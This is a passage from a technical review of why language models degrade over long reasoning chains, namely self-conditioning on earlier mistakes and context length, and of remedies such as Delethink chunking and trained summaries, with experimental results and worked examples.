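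The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain an error.

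Models stayed near perfect over long runs when each step only required looking up numbers or only required adding two of them. Accuracy declined slowly when the user gave the numbers and the model just kept a running total, and much faster when the model also had to look up each number.

Accuracy fell from turn to turn, possibly because the context was getting longer and possibly because it was filling up with the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, a decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy at that same turn falls as the share of errors rises, the cause is self-conditioning, meaning that earlier mistakes in the context make the model more likely to make new ones.

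The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, and each increase in the share of injected errors lowered accuracy further.

Larger models handled length much better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in the prompt. Models continue the pattern they find there, even if it is a series of wrong totals. If so, a larger model's greater skill at continuing patterns would not protect it from self-conditioning.

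The researchers tried three remedies that needed no further training:

- Asking the model to recheck its total every turn gave mixed results. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and some made new arithmetic errors while checking.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn gave only a small improvement.
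- A sliding window, which kept only the most recent turns in the context, improved performance significantly in Gemma3-12B. Smaller windows worked better.

The sliding window is a simple context reset. It works here because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word, so the model doesn't need the turns that the window drops. Because the window leaves both fewer tokens and fewer visible errors in the context, the test can't show which reduction helped.

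### Why thinking models did not self-condition

Self-conditioning disappeared in a repeat of the test with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the protection may come from how the conversation was stored, because the software removed the models' thinking from earlier turns and kept only their answers. The researchers read some of the chains and found that the models did not refer back to those answers. The models may have been working from the user's words, which were still correct.

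If the second explanation is right, the result supports context resets as much as thinking, and some of the other tests support this explanation. Limiting the history reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, so a reset can help without special training. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned when artificial reasoning with errors stayed in their history. But those models had neither the training nor the reset, so comparing them with thinking models does not separate the two effects. A direct test would compare one thinking model's accuracy when its old thinking is kept and when it is removed.

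The recovery experiments support the first explanation. The wrong steps stayed in the same chain as the reasoning that followed, and most reasoning models still overcame them. Training alone may therefore provide some protection, at least against a few errors in a problem the model can solve. This matters because Anthropic's newer models mostly keep earlier reasoning by default, and they could lose the protection if it came only from removing that reasoning.

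Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. The models differed widely on this easy task, but these results are from 2025 and don't indicate current limits, since all four models have had successors.

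Dividing the same work into more turns did not reliably help. Qwen3-32B did worse with many turns of few words each, while Gemma3-12B did best at the two extremes and failed badly in between. Developers may therefore have to find the best stage size separately for each model.

Self-conditioning is harder to establish in realistic work. The researchers searched annotated records of failed agent runs for cases where the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. Based on their reading of the annotations, they estimate that these cases made up about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it has the same weakness every time, even if the record of its first attempt has no influence on it. Only an experiment that alters the agent's history can distinguish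 between these explanations.

### Harm from length alone

The decline with an error-free history shows that a long context can do harm even when everything in it is correct. This might happen because the model fails to find the relevant part of a long text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether that failure fully explains the harm.

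In one study, researchers split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into the information needed and the question, then inserted thousands of irrelevant tokens between the two, at first from essays by the investor Paul Graham. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, the same number as without the added tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

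Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank spaces as filler, so the filler's content was not the only cause. In one example, 25,000 spaces separate the conditions x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46 from the question. The model copies out the conditions correctly and works out that x2 is 100, but three lines later it writes that it does not have the value of x2 and cannot answer.

Accuracy fell even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the problem. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. Accuracy also fell when they moved the information after the filler, next to the question.

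The effect varied widely among commercial models tested with blank spaces. On school mathematics with 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score fell 7.0 percentage points from 87.8%, while Gemini's rose 6.2 points from 83.2%. On general knowledge, Claude 3.5's score fell 67.6 points from 82.2%, while GPT-4o's fell only 1.0. These differences suggest that the harm from length depends on how developers built and trained each model. All of these models are now old.

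Du and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The model first recites the relevant information, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only that text and the question. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, this raised GPT-4o's already high scores by up to 4%.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested a wider range of models, 18 in all, and found that every one became less reliable as the input grew. Chroma makes retrieval software and so has an interest in shorter inputs. It hid a sentence in a long document and asked a question that the sentence answered. It then added text without changing the sentence or the question, so the task itself did not become harder. Reliability fell faster when the question and the sentence had less in common.

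The results with distractors matter most for reasoning chains. A distractor is a sentence on the question's subject that does not answer it. If the question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best advice from a professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm became clearer in longer inputs. A long chain of thought produces similar material, since its abandoned attempts and the values it later replaced all concern the problem being solved. Neither Chroma nor Du and colleagues tested this directly, because the extra text in their experiments came from outside the model.

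In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated AIME competition problems in one prompt and had the model solve them in order. They scored only the last answer, which the model produced after its own reasoning on the earlier problems. All five models with public weights, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, but the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four.

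To look for a mechanism, the researchers measured attention in some of the open models while the models solved the last of four problems. At each step, a transformer divides a total attention weight of 1 over the text it can read. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of that weight went to the earlier problems and their solutions, which were of no use for solving the last one. They conclude that old reasoning dilutes attention and that models need resets within a chain of thought.

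The measurement shows that the models attended to useless text, but not that this caused the errors. Some of that attention may have been harmless. Du and colleagues also found a decline when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all, so dilution cannot be the only mechanism. Answers that ran past the limit of 128,000 tokens counted as wrong, which may explain part of the fall on later problems. Golikov and colleagues did not test whether a reset would restore accuracy. Their baseline is solving the last problem in a fresh context, but there the model needs nothing from the earlier problems. In a real chain of reasoning, it needs some of the old text.

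### An error rate that rises with each step

If longer contexts and earlier mistakes both make errors more likely, the probability of an error should increase along the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, write the error rate at step *d* as a straight line:

ε(*d*) = ε<sub>0</sub> + γ*d* ÷ *L*<sub>eff</sub>

Here ε<sub>0</sub> is the error rate at the start, γ sets how fast it grows, and *L*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its earlier text. Adding up the error rates over *m* steps gives an upper limit on the probability of a chain without errors:

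success ≤ exp(−*m*ε<sub>0</sub> − γ*m*(*m* + 1) ÷ 2*L*<sub>eff</sub>)

The first term in the exponent approximates the compounding of a constant error rate. The second grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is small at first but dominates later.

The researchers tested the idea on puzzles that require a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed at least 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Success fell faster than it would at a constant error rate, where 78% over 10 moves would mean 47% over 30 and 29% over 50. The fitted curve drops to 50% success at 22 moves. Across the twelve models in the study, that point ranged from 19 to 31 moves.

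These figures could reflect a rising error rate, but they could also reflect the difficulty of finding longer solutions. The number of moves is the length of the shortest solution, and puzzles with longer solutions are also harder to search, so a model might fail to find the moves even if it tracks each one perfectly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the error rates from overall success and did not measure them step by step. Their proposed cause, a spreading of attention as the chain grows, accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors their explanation requires. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the key parts of the text, which they did not measure separately. The injected-error experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives better evidence that per-step accuracy itself declines, because its steps never become harder.

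An invented example shows how much a slow rise in the error rate can matter. Suppose a model's error rate at step *d* is 0.001 + 0.00001*d*, and every error is fatal. The rate rises from about 0.001 at the first step to 0.006 at step 500. A test of the first few steps would show 99.9% accuracy, from which the simple formula predicts 61% success over 500 steps. The actual success rate is about 17%, and the horizon length at 50% success is about 285 steps instead of the predicted 693.

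Suppose the 500 steps are split into five stages of 100, and each context reset returns the error rate to its starting value. Whether staging helps then depends on how often the correct state is passed across the four stage boundaries.

| Arrangement | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Constant error rate of 0.001, with or without perfect resets | 61% |
| Rising error rate, single long context | 17% |
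| Rising error rate, four resets that never lose the state | 47% |
| Rising error rate, four resets that each lose the state 5% of the time | 38% |
| Rising error rate, four resets that each lose the state 22% of the time | 17% |

In this example, resets help if each one loses the correct state less than about 22% of the time. That margin exists only because a longer context raises the error rate. If the rate rose because later steps were harder, a reset wouldn't lower it. If the rate didn't rise at all, a reset would only add another chance to lose the state.

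## How can a model reason in fixed-size chunks?

Delethink, which Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in October 2025, splits a model's reasoning into fixed-size chunks so that long chains take less compute. Models that reason this way do about as well on competition mathematics as models that keep the whole chain in context, and the compute saved grows with the length of the chain. It is much less clear whether the method also reduces drift, because nothing in it checks the text carried from one chunk to the next.

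### The procedure

Three numbers define a Delethink run. *C* is the maximum number of reasoning tokens the model can have in its context at once, *m* is the number of tokens carried across each boundary, and *I* is the maximum number of chunks.

1. The model reads the question and writes up to *C* tokens of reasoning.
2. If the model has finished its answer, the run ends.
3. Otherwise the software clears the context. It builds a new prompt from the question, the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan, and the last *m* tokens of the latest chunk.
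4. The model continues from that prompt for up to *C* − *m* new tokens.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model finishes or has used *I* chunks.

The first chunk adds up to *C* tokens and each of the other *I* − 1 chunks adds up to *C* − *m*, so

maximum reasoning length = *C* + (*I* − 1)(*C* − *m*)

The main experiments use *C* = 8K, *m* = 4K and *I* = 5, where K is roughly a thousand tokens. The limit is 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K. With 23 chunks it rises to 96K, although the model's context never holds more than about 8K tokens of reasoning at once.

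At these settings, any sentence after the opening stays readable for another 4K to 8K tokens and then disappears. Suppose a model works out at token 5,000 that *x* = 12. That line survives the first reset, but the second reset, at about token 12,000, deletes it. If the model needs *x* later and hasn't repeated the value in the meantime, it must work it out again.

The reset also clears the model's stored computations, so only text carries over to the next chunk. A transformer normally saves intermediate results for each token in the KV cache to avoid processing the token twice. After a reset, different text comes before the carried tokens, so the model has to process them again.

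Aghajohari and colleagues call this "Markovian thinking", after the mathematical term for a process whose future depends only on its current state. Delethink fits this description by design, because the model can read only the current state. It is harder to ensure that the state contains enough to solve the problem. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) points out that shortening a history does not guarantee this. Two histories should share a state only if they have the same prospects from that point on.

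A model can finish a sum from the running total and the numbers still to add. To finish a half-solved seating plan, it may also need to know which arrangements it has already ruled out. Even a state that includes everything needed can contain an error, such as the carried total of 13 in the earlier sum.

### How training rewards a useful carried state

Delethink works without extra training, but developers can also train a model to reason in chunks. The reward is 1 if the model reaches the correct final answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each question eight times, and the training uses DeepSeek-R1's formula to calculate each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's. Every token in every chunk of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.

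Suppose two of the eight attempts restate an important intermediate result before it disappears and reach the right answer, while the other six lose it and fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failed ones about −0.6. The update makes the text of the two successful attempts more likely, including the sentence that restated the result.

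The reward does not score the carried text, so the model learns to restate useful results only to the extent that doing so correlates with correct answers over many attempts. Each training step uses 1,024 attempts, and the main run had 1,000 steps. An attempt that runs out of chunks also scores 0, so the model learns to finish in time.

It is unclear how much of this skill comes from the training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored as well in chunks as in a single long context. Reasoning models often repeat themselves, which may carry most of the necessary facts from one chunk to the next. The sample chunks that Aghajohari and colleagues print from a trained model read like ordinary reasoning, with no separate summary for the next chunk.

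### What the chunks save

Attention relates each token to every earlier one, so a context of *n* tokens involves about *n*² ÷ 2 pairs. A single long context of 24,000 tokens, not counting the short question, has about 288 million pairs.

In Delethink, the first chunk of 8K tokens has 32 million pairs. Each later chunk also has 32 million: 8 million among the 4K carried tokens, which the model has to process again, 16 million between the carried tokens and the 4K new ones, and 8 million among the new ones. Five chunks have 160 million pairs, so the single context takes 1.8 times as much compute as Delethink. At 96K tokens, the single context has 4,608 million pairs, 6.3 times as many as the 736 million in Delethink's 23 chunks.

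Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average chain of 96K tokens takes 27 H100-months (months of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor) in a single long context and 7 with Delethink. The ratio is 3.9, well below the 6.3 from the pair count, because that count covers only part of the work.

A transformer's non-attention layers process each token separately, so their computation per token doesn't depend on the length of the context. A single context puts 96K tokens through these layers, while Delethink puts 23 × 8K = 184K through them because it processes the carried tokens twice. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the experiments, the two methods need equal computation at about 30K tokens, which implies that these layers use as much computation on one token as attending to about 11,000 earlier tokens does. The last column of the table uses this figure to estimate the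 total computation saved.

| Reasoning length | Chunks | Saving in attention pairs | Estimated saving in all computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24K | 5 | 1.8 times | none (about 9% more work) |
| 96K | 23 | 6.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 million | 249 | 63 times | 17 times |

The last estimate matches the seventeenfold saving that Aghajohari and colleagues calculate for a million tokens. But at 96K tokens, the estimated saving in computation is smaller than their 3.9-fold saving in processor time. Much of the difference comes from memory use. A processor generates many chains at once, and each needs its own KV cache. In a single long context these caches keep growing, so fewer chains fit in memory and generation slows down, whereas Delethink's caches stop growing at the chunk size.

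The effect already appears at 24K tokens, where Delethink saves no computation. Delethink generated 8,500 tokens per second on each processor, compared with 6,000 for the single context. Updating the network took 80 seconds instead of 70, but the whole training step still fell from 248.5 seconds to 215. The "40% faster" in the published paper's summary therefore refers to generating text, and a full training step took about 13% less time.

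The 27-month figure is a projection based on the time single training steps took at several average lengths. The researchers projected it because they could not afford to train the single-context model at 96K tokens.

### Accuracy at the same length

To compare accuracy, the researchers trained two copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems. One copy reasoned in a single long context and the other in 8K chunks, using Delethink, each for up to 24K tokens. They tuned the training settings for the single context and reused them for Delethink, which should have favoured the single context, if either.

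In the first version of the paper, Delethink scored higher than the single context on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition. It matched the single context or did slightly better on doctoral-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). In the version published at ICLR 2026, the researchers claim only that the two methods perform equally well. This claim is safer because two training runs can differ by chance. The researchers averaged over many answers to each question, but this makes only the chance variation in the answers small.

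A third copy, limited to 8K tokens in total, scored 5.5% below Delethink. The additional chunks therefore improved Delethink's score, even though the model could no longer read most of its earlier reasoning.

The researchers then raised the limit to 96K and trained the Delethink model for another 150 steps on harder problems. It reached 49% on the 2024 AIME, with solutions averaging 36K tokens. There is no single-context model to compare it with at that length, and the harder problems may account for some of the gain.

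### Beyond the trained length

When allowed to reason for longer than in training, the single-context model stopped improving near its limit of 24K tokens, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128K. The Delethink model solved some 2025 AIME problems only after reasoning for up to 140K tokens.

Much of this gain comes from running the model in chunks, regardless of how it was trained. When Aghajohari and colleagues ran the model they had trained in a single long context in chunks instead, its accuracy rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. They suggest that a model which never has more than 8K tokens of reasoning in its context behaves as if it still has plenty of room, so it reasons for longer before ending its answer. They report that the effect disappears with 16K chunks. If they are right, the chunks helped by delaying the end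 of the reasoning, and the gain is little evidence that each step became more reliable.

Models that weren't trained to reason in chunks show a similar pattern. The table compares each model's accuracy when it reasons in a single long context with its accuracy when it reasons in chunks.

| Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
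| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.2% → 37.6% | 24.2% → 29.7% | 33.7% → 34.6% | 18.8% → 19.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.1% → 64.8% | 39.3% → 47.5% | 49.5% → 50.1% | 38.2% → 40.1% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% → 72.6% | 52.9% → 52.5% | 59.1% → 57.5% | 51.7% → not reported |

The smallest model's gain on the 2024 AIME came with up to 128K tokens of chunked reasoning, whereas the single-context runs had a limit of 32K. The gains are large for the two smaller models on mathematics and small or absent elsewhere.

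### How much text must cross the boundary?

The amount of text that must be carried from one chunk to the next depends on the model and the task. Aghajohari and colleagues kept the chunk size at 8K tokens and varied the carried text from 1K to 7K, with a total limit of about 44K. The distilled models scored about the same at every setting. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a much larger context window and writes longer chains of reasoning, did better on mathematics and programming with more carried text.

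Carrying more text also takes more computation, so a model that needs a large carried state loses much of the saving from chunking. With 7K carried tokens in an 8K chunk, only 1K tokens are new, and a chain of 44K takes 37 chunks. Counted as before, that is about 1,184 million pairs, more than the 968 million of a single long context. With 1K carried tokens, the chain takes six chunks and 192 million pairs.

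Chunks can also be too short. With *C* = 2K, untrained models almost never finished within the limit and kept writing without settling on an answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved with training even at 2K, but it stayed below the versions with 4K and 8K chunks. Without training, that model did better on several tests with 4K chunks than with 8K, possibly because it stopped even later.

Larger models needed larger chunks. Without training, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched its single-context accuracy with 16K chunks, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, nearly matched its own. Both fell short of that accuracy with 8K chunks. Two methods with similar totals can still solve different questions. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3 solved 121 questions with both methods, and each method solved 18 that the other missed. Some of those differences would probably also appear between two runs of the same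 method.

The researchers chose crosswords as a task likely to make the method fail. A solver has to remember the grid and every word found so far, which may not fit in the text carried between chunks. Qwen3 with 16K chunks got about 32% of the words right on 7×7 puzzles and 20% on 14×14 puzzles, compared with 33% and 24% in a single long context. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports that Delethink also falls well behind on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and notes that everything outside the carried tail is lost.

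### Variants from 2026

Later designs keep the context bounded but change what passes from one stage to the next. *InftyThink+* (2026) and *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) have the model write a summary for the next stage.

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, avoid restarts. Their method keeps the prompt and the last few thousand tokens, and drops older tokens one at a time as the model writes. The model never reprocesses carried-over text. Without further training, existing models ran three times faster at the same accuracy. The researchers attribute the advantage to models writing more tokens in a given time, and say the individual tokens are no better.

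They also compared their sliding method with a restart version modelled on Delethink, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME. The restart version could reach good accuracy, but the sliding method offered a better balance of speed and accuracy. The restart version carried only 256 tokens across each boundary, compared with 4K in Delethink, so this isn't a replication of Delethink.

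Sliding also differs from a reset because the model keeps its stored computations for recent tokens, which it made while older text was still in view. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) tested whether information can survive this way by giving models a secret code and letting it pass out of the window. The models could sometimes still retrieve the code, although the experiments do not show that they would do so reliably. Delethink discards these computations at each reset, so the model loses any fact it has not written down again.

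Short tasks can show the loss from discarding text more clearly. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in a passage over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. On school mathematics with a limit of 1,024 tokens, one such model scored 63.2 when it could see its full reasoning and 48.9 when it had only a bounded state. The chunks were only 128 tokens long, and these models work differently from the ones in the Delethink experiments, so the loss may not be the same size in those models.

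### Little evidence about drift

Delethink removes two of the causes of failure in long chains by limiting the length of the context and deleting old mistakes along with everything else. A model that read at most 8K tokens of its own reasoning was about as accurate as one that could read all 24K. If long contexts or old mistakes did serious harm at 24K tokens, the first model should have been clearly more accurate. Both harms may be small for this model and these problems, or the benefit of a cleaner context may have offset the loss of useful facts. Final accuracy can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be to plant an error shortly before a chunk boundary and compare how often the model recovers with and without the reset.

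Each chunk starts with the original question, which brings the model back to the task. Muennighoff and colleagues show that this matters when old text is removed. When their sliding window dropped the prompt too, accuracy soon stopped rising because the model no longer had the problem in its context. This result supports keeping the question in a bounded context, but it doesn't show that repeating the question helps when it is still there.

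But nothing re-grounds the intermediate results, so a wrong value that the model keeps repeating can cross every boundary.

In an experiment relevant to answer drift, Aghajohari and colleagues forced a single-context model to continue after it had finished by cutting off its ending and adding the word "Wait". As they forced more continuations, the average chain grew from about 17K to 25K tokens and accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell. On one geometry problem, the model reached the correct answer, 113, and repeated it after two forced continuations, but changed it to 15 after a third. With Delethink, which reasons in chunks, longer reasoning raised accuracy. But Delethink stops when the model finishes and never makes it reconsider a final answer, so the comparison does not show that the resets between chunks caused the difference.

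A trace from the trained Delethink model shows that drift can still occur when every prompt includes the question. The problem asks for the longest interval that contains more multiples of 2021 than of 2000. The model first uses A for the number of multiples of 2021 and B for the number of multiples of 2000. It later swaps the letters and accepts an interval with two multiples of 2000 and one of 2021, because A is greater than B. A single example can't show that a reset caused the swap, and models also make such mistakes in a single long context. But comparing the result with the question would have exposed the mistake, and no step in the procedure made the model do so.

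## What should a summary carry from one stage to the next?

A good summary lets a model continue as it would have with its full history. Copying only the last few thousand tokens, as Delethink does, loses most early results that the model hasn't repeated. A summary can keep them, but the summarizer has to judge which ones later steps will need. In experiments with small models on mathematics, most of the gain came from dropping old text, and better summaries added a little more. On puzzles with many facts to remember, a poor summary was sometimes worse than no reset.

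### When is a summary good enough?

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* expresses the ideal as a condition on the model's predictions:

π(· | *S*) ≈ π(· | *C*), where *S* is much shorter than *C*

Here π stands for the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations, *C* is the full context, and *S* is the shorter state that replaces it. The condition applies only while the model still reasons reliably from *C*. Once a long context has degraded the model's reasoning, a summary that met the condition would reproduce the degraded reasoning, so the summary has to come before that point.

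A summary that meets the condition preserves both good reasoning and mistakes, because the model goes on using the same results for the same goal. In the earlier sum of 3, 4, 5 and 6, for example, the model writes 7 + 5 = 13. Suppose that with all its working in context, the model would add 6 to 13 in eight runs out of ten and notice the mistake in the other two.

- "Total 13, 6 still to add" fails the condition. Without the working, the model would now reach 19 almost every time.
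- "Total 12, 6 still to add" leads to the right answer but also fails, because the model no longer continues as it would have.
- A summary that meets the condition keeps the 13 and enough of the working for the model to catch the slip about as often as before.

The same paper introduces TruSuCo (short for "truncate, summarize, continue"), in which one model, the solver, does the reasoning and another writes the summaries. The summarizer's instructions follow the condition closely: copy numbers exactly, do not continue the work, and leave apparent errors uncorrected. The researchers also instruct it to write in the solver's voice, including words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", but to drop false starts and repeated checks. Dropping these may reduce accuracy, since von Recum and colleagues found that models became less accurate after a rewording with few expressions of doubt. The TruSuCo researchers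 did not test how often the solver still caught errors planted before a summary.

### Learning from examples or from final answers

The simplest way to teach a model to summarize its reasoning is to train it on examples. *InftyThink* (2025) builds them from DeepSeek-R1's finished reasoning chains for mathematics problems. A program cuts each chain at sentence or paragraph breaks into segments of up to 4K tokens. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then summarizes the progress after each segment. This turned 220,000 chains into 333,000 training examples, each starting from the question and the latest summary. After training, the model writes its own summaries and stops when it produces a conclusion instead of another summary.

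Models trained this way usually did better than models trained on the uncut chains, and smaller models gained most. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32.9% to 44.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 43.9% to 53.0% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. A 32-billion-parameter model gained about five points on GPQA-Diamond but lost half a point on MATH500, an easier mathematics test.

Some of the gain came from having room to finish. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on uncut chains hit its 16K-token limit in 32% of its AIME attempts. But doubling the limit raised its accuracy only from 16.0% to 18.8%, while the staged version reached 26.0%.

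Summaries also worked less well when the model had not been trained to continue from them. The researchers took a model trained on ordinary chains, interrupted it every 4K tokens and prompted it to continue from a summary. Its AIME score rose slightly with summaries written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from 24.8% to 26.7%, but its science score fell from 34.7% to 31.9%. Training the same model on the staged examples raised its AIME score to 29.4% and its science score to 35.5%.

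Imitation has a built-in limit. The larger model summarizes each segment without seeing what the rest of the chain will use, and the training rewards similarity to its text whether or not the summary proves useful. *InftyThink+* therefore adds reinforcement learning after a similar first phase. The model works through a problem in up to five stages and, as in Delethink, the final answer determines the reward for all of them. An optional second factor favours short solutions:

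reward = correctness × (1 − ((number of stages − 1) ÷ 5)²)

A correct answer after three stages earns 0.84 and one after five stages earns 0.36, while a wrong answer always earns 0.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in both formats. With the correctness reward alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 38.8% in a single long context and from 29.5% to 50.9% in stages. Adding the factor for short solutions gave an accuracy of 44.0% and roughly halved the number of tokens across four tests. The advantage of stages was much smaller for a 4-billion-parameter model, which reached 50.3% in a single context and 52.3% in stages.

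Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how the model used summaries. The researchers replaced the model's own summaries with ones written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This raised the AIME score from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. The trained model may have learned to write better summaries, or summaries that suit its own way of continuing the reasoning, but this test does not distinguish between the two.

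Timing mattered about as much. Forcing the trained model to stop after 5K tokens, instead of letting it choose when to end each stage, lowered the same score by 2.5 points.

When the correct state is known at every point, a model can be trained on it directly. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that reads a question in short pieces and writes a brief thought where one is needed, such as "tails" after a coin flip. A small network compresses the thought into a fixed-size set of numbers and adds it to the next piece. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), described later in this section, instead leaves the model to determine the state itself.

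On problems that track several changing variables, a model that carried forward a small state, trained on up to 20 changes and tested on up to 100, reached 87.2% accuracy, against 35.5% for a written chain of thought. On school mathematics it scored 42.2%, against 60.5% for the chain of thought. The small state worked better when the task defined what to track.

### How TruSuCo rewards a summary

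Instead of rewarding the final answer, TruSuCo scores each summary by its effect on the solver's next tokens:

1. The solver writes 4,096 tokens of reasoning on a question.
2. With all of that reasoning in context, it writes eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens each. The system stores them.
3. The summarizer writes eight candidate summaries of everything except the last 128 tokens, which stay word for word.
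4. For each candidate, the system measures how likely the solver finds the stored continuations when it reads the summary and those 128 tokens instead of the full reasoning.
5. Training makes the summaries with the highest scores more likely. The solver itself never changes.

For the *i*-th token of a continuation, *y*<sub>i</sub>, the effect of replacing the full reasoning with a state *s* is

Δ<sub>i</sub>(*s*) = log π(*y*<sub>i</sub> | question, *s*, earlier tokens) − log π(*y*<sub>i</sub> | question, full reasoning, earlier tokens)

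The "earlier tokens" are those already written in the continuation. Δ is 0 when the state predicts the token as well as the full reasoning does, and negative when it predicts the token less well. Plain imitation would average Δ over all tokens, but the researchers found that this strongly favours copying the end of the reasoning, probably because most tokens in a continuation depend on the text just before them. For example, the last few lines predict the rest of an equation very well, even if they omit a result that the model will soon need.

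TruSuCo corrects for this by first measuring how well a copy of the last 640 tokens would do. It then gives each token a weight equal to the loss that copying causes there:

*w*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, −Δ<sub>i</sub>(copied tail))

score for one continuation = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> × min(Δ<sub>i</sub>(*s*), 0) ÷ Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Tokens that the copied tail predicts perfectly well have no weight. Taking the minimum stops a gain on one token from cancelling a loss on another. The reward is the average score over the continuations, minus 1 if the summary hits its 512-token limit.

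For example, suppose a continuation has 100 tokens, 99 of them ordinary. The solver gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.90 from the full reasoning, 0.90 from the copied tail and 0.85 from a summary. The remaining token states a result from much earlier, and its probabilities are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.60, in the same order.

| State | Δ for each ordinary token | Δ for the early result | Plain average | Weighted score |
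|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied tail | 0 | −1.39 | −0.014 | −1.39 |
| Summary | −0.06 | −0.29 | −0.059 | −0.29 |

Scores closer to 0 are better, so plain imitation prefers the copied tail and the weighted score prefers the summary.

The reward never uses the correct answer, so training needs little data or compute: about 2,500 mathematics questions and five to six hours on three H100 processors for the larger solver. For the same reason, a summary that corrected 13 to 12 would score badly if the stored continuations used 13. If the continuations rechecked the sum, a summary that left out the working would also lose points. But the continuations end after 1,024 tokens, so the reward does little to encourage keeping a fact that the solver will first need much later.

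### Sixty-four multiplications

To separate the benefit of dropping text from the benefit of a better summary, the TruSuCo researchers tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 24 prompts. Each prompt contained 64 unrelated multiplications of a three-digit number by a two-digit one, such as 730 × 74, which the model had to answer in order. The researchers ran each method 16 times per prompt and allowed up to 49,152 tokens per run. Only the first answer to each multiplication counted, and a missing answer was marked wrong.

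Every method except the single long context cut the reasoning after each 2,048 tokens and continued from the question and a state of at most 256 tokens.

| What the next stage reads besides the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All earlier reasoning (single long context) | 46.9% |
| The first 100 tokens of the first chunk and the last 156 tokens (Delethink without training) | 70.7% |
| An untrained summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
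| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A trained summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
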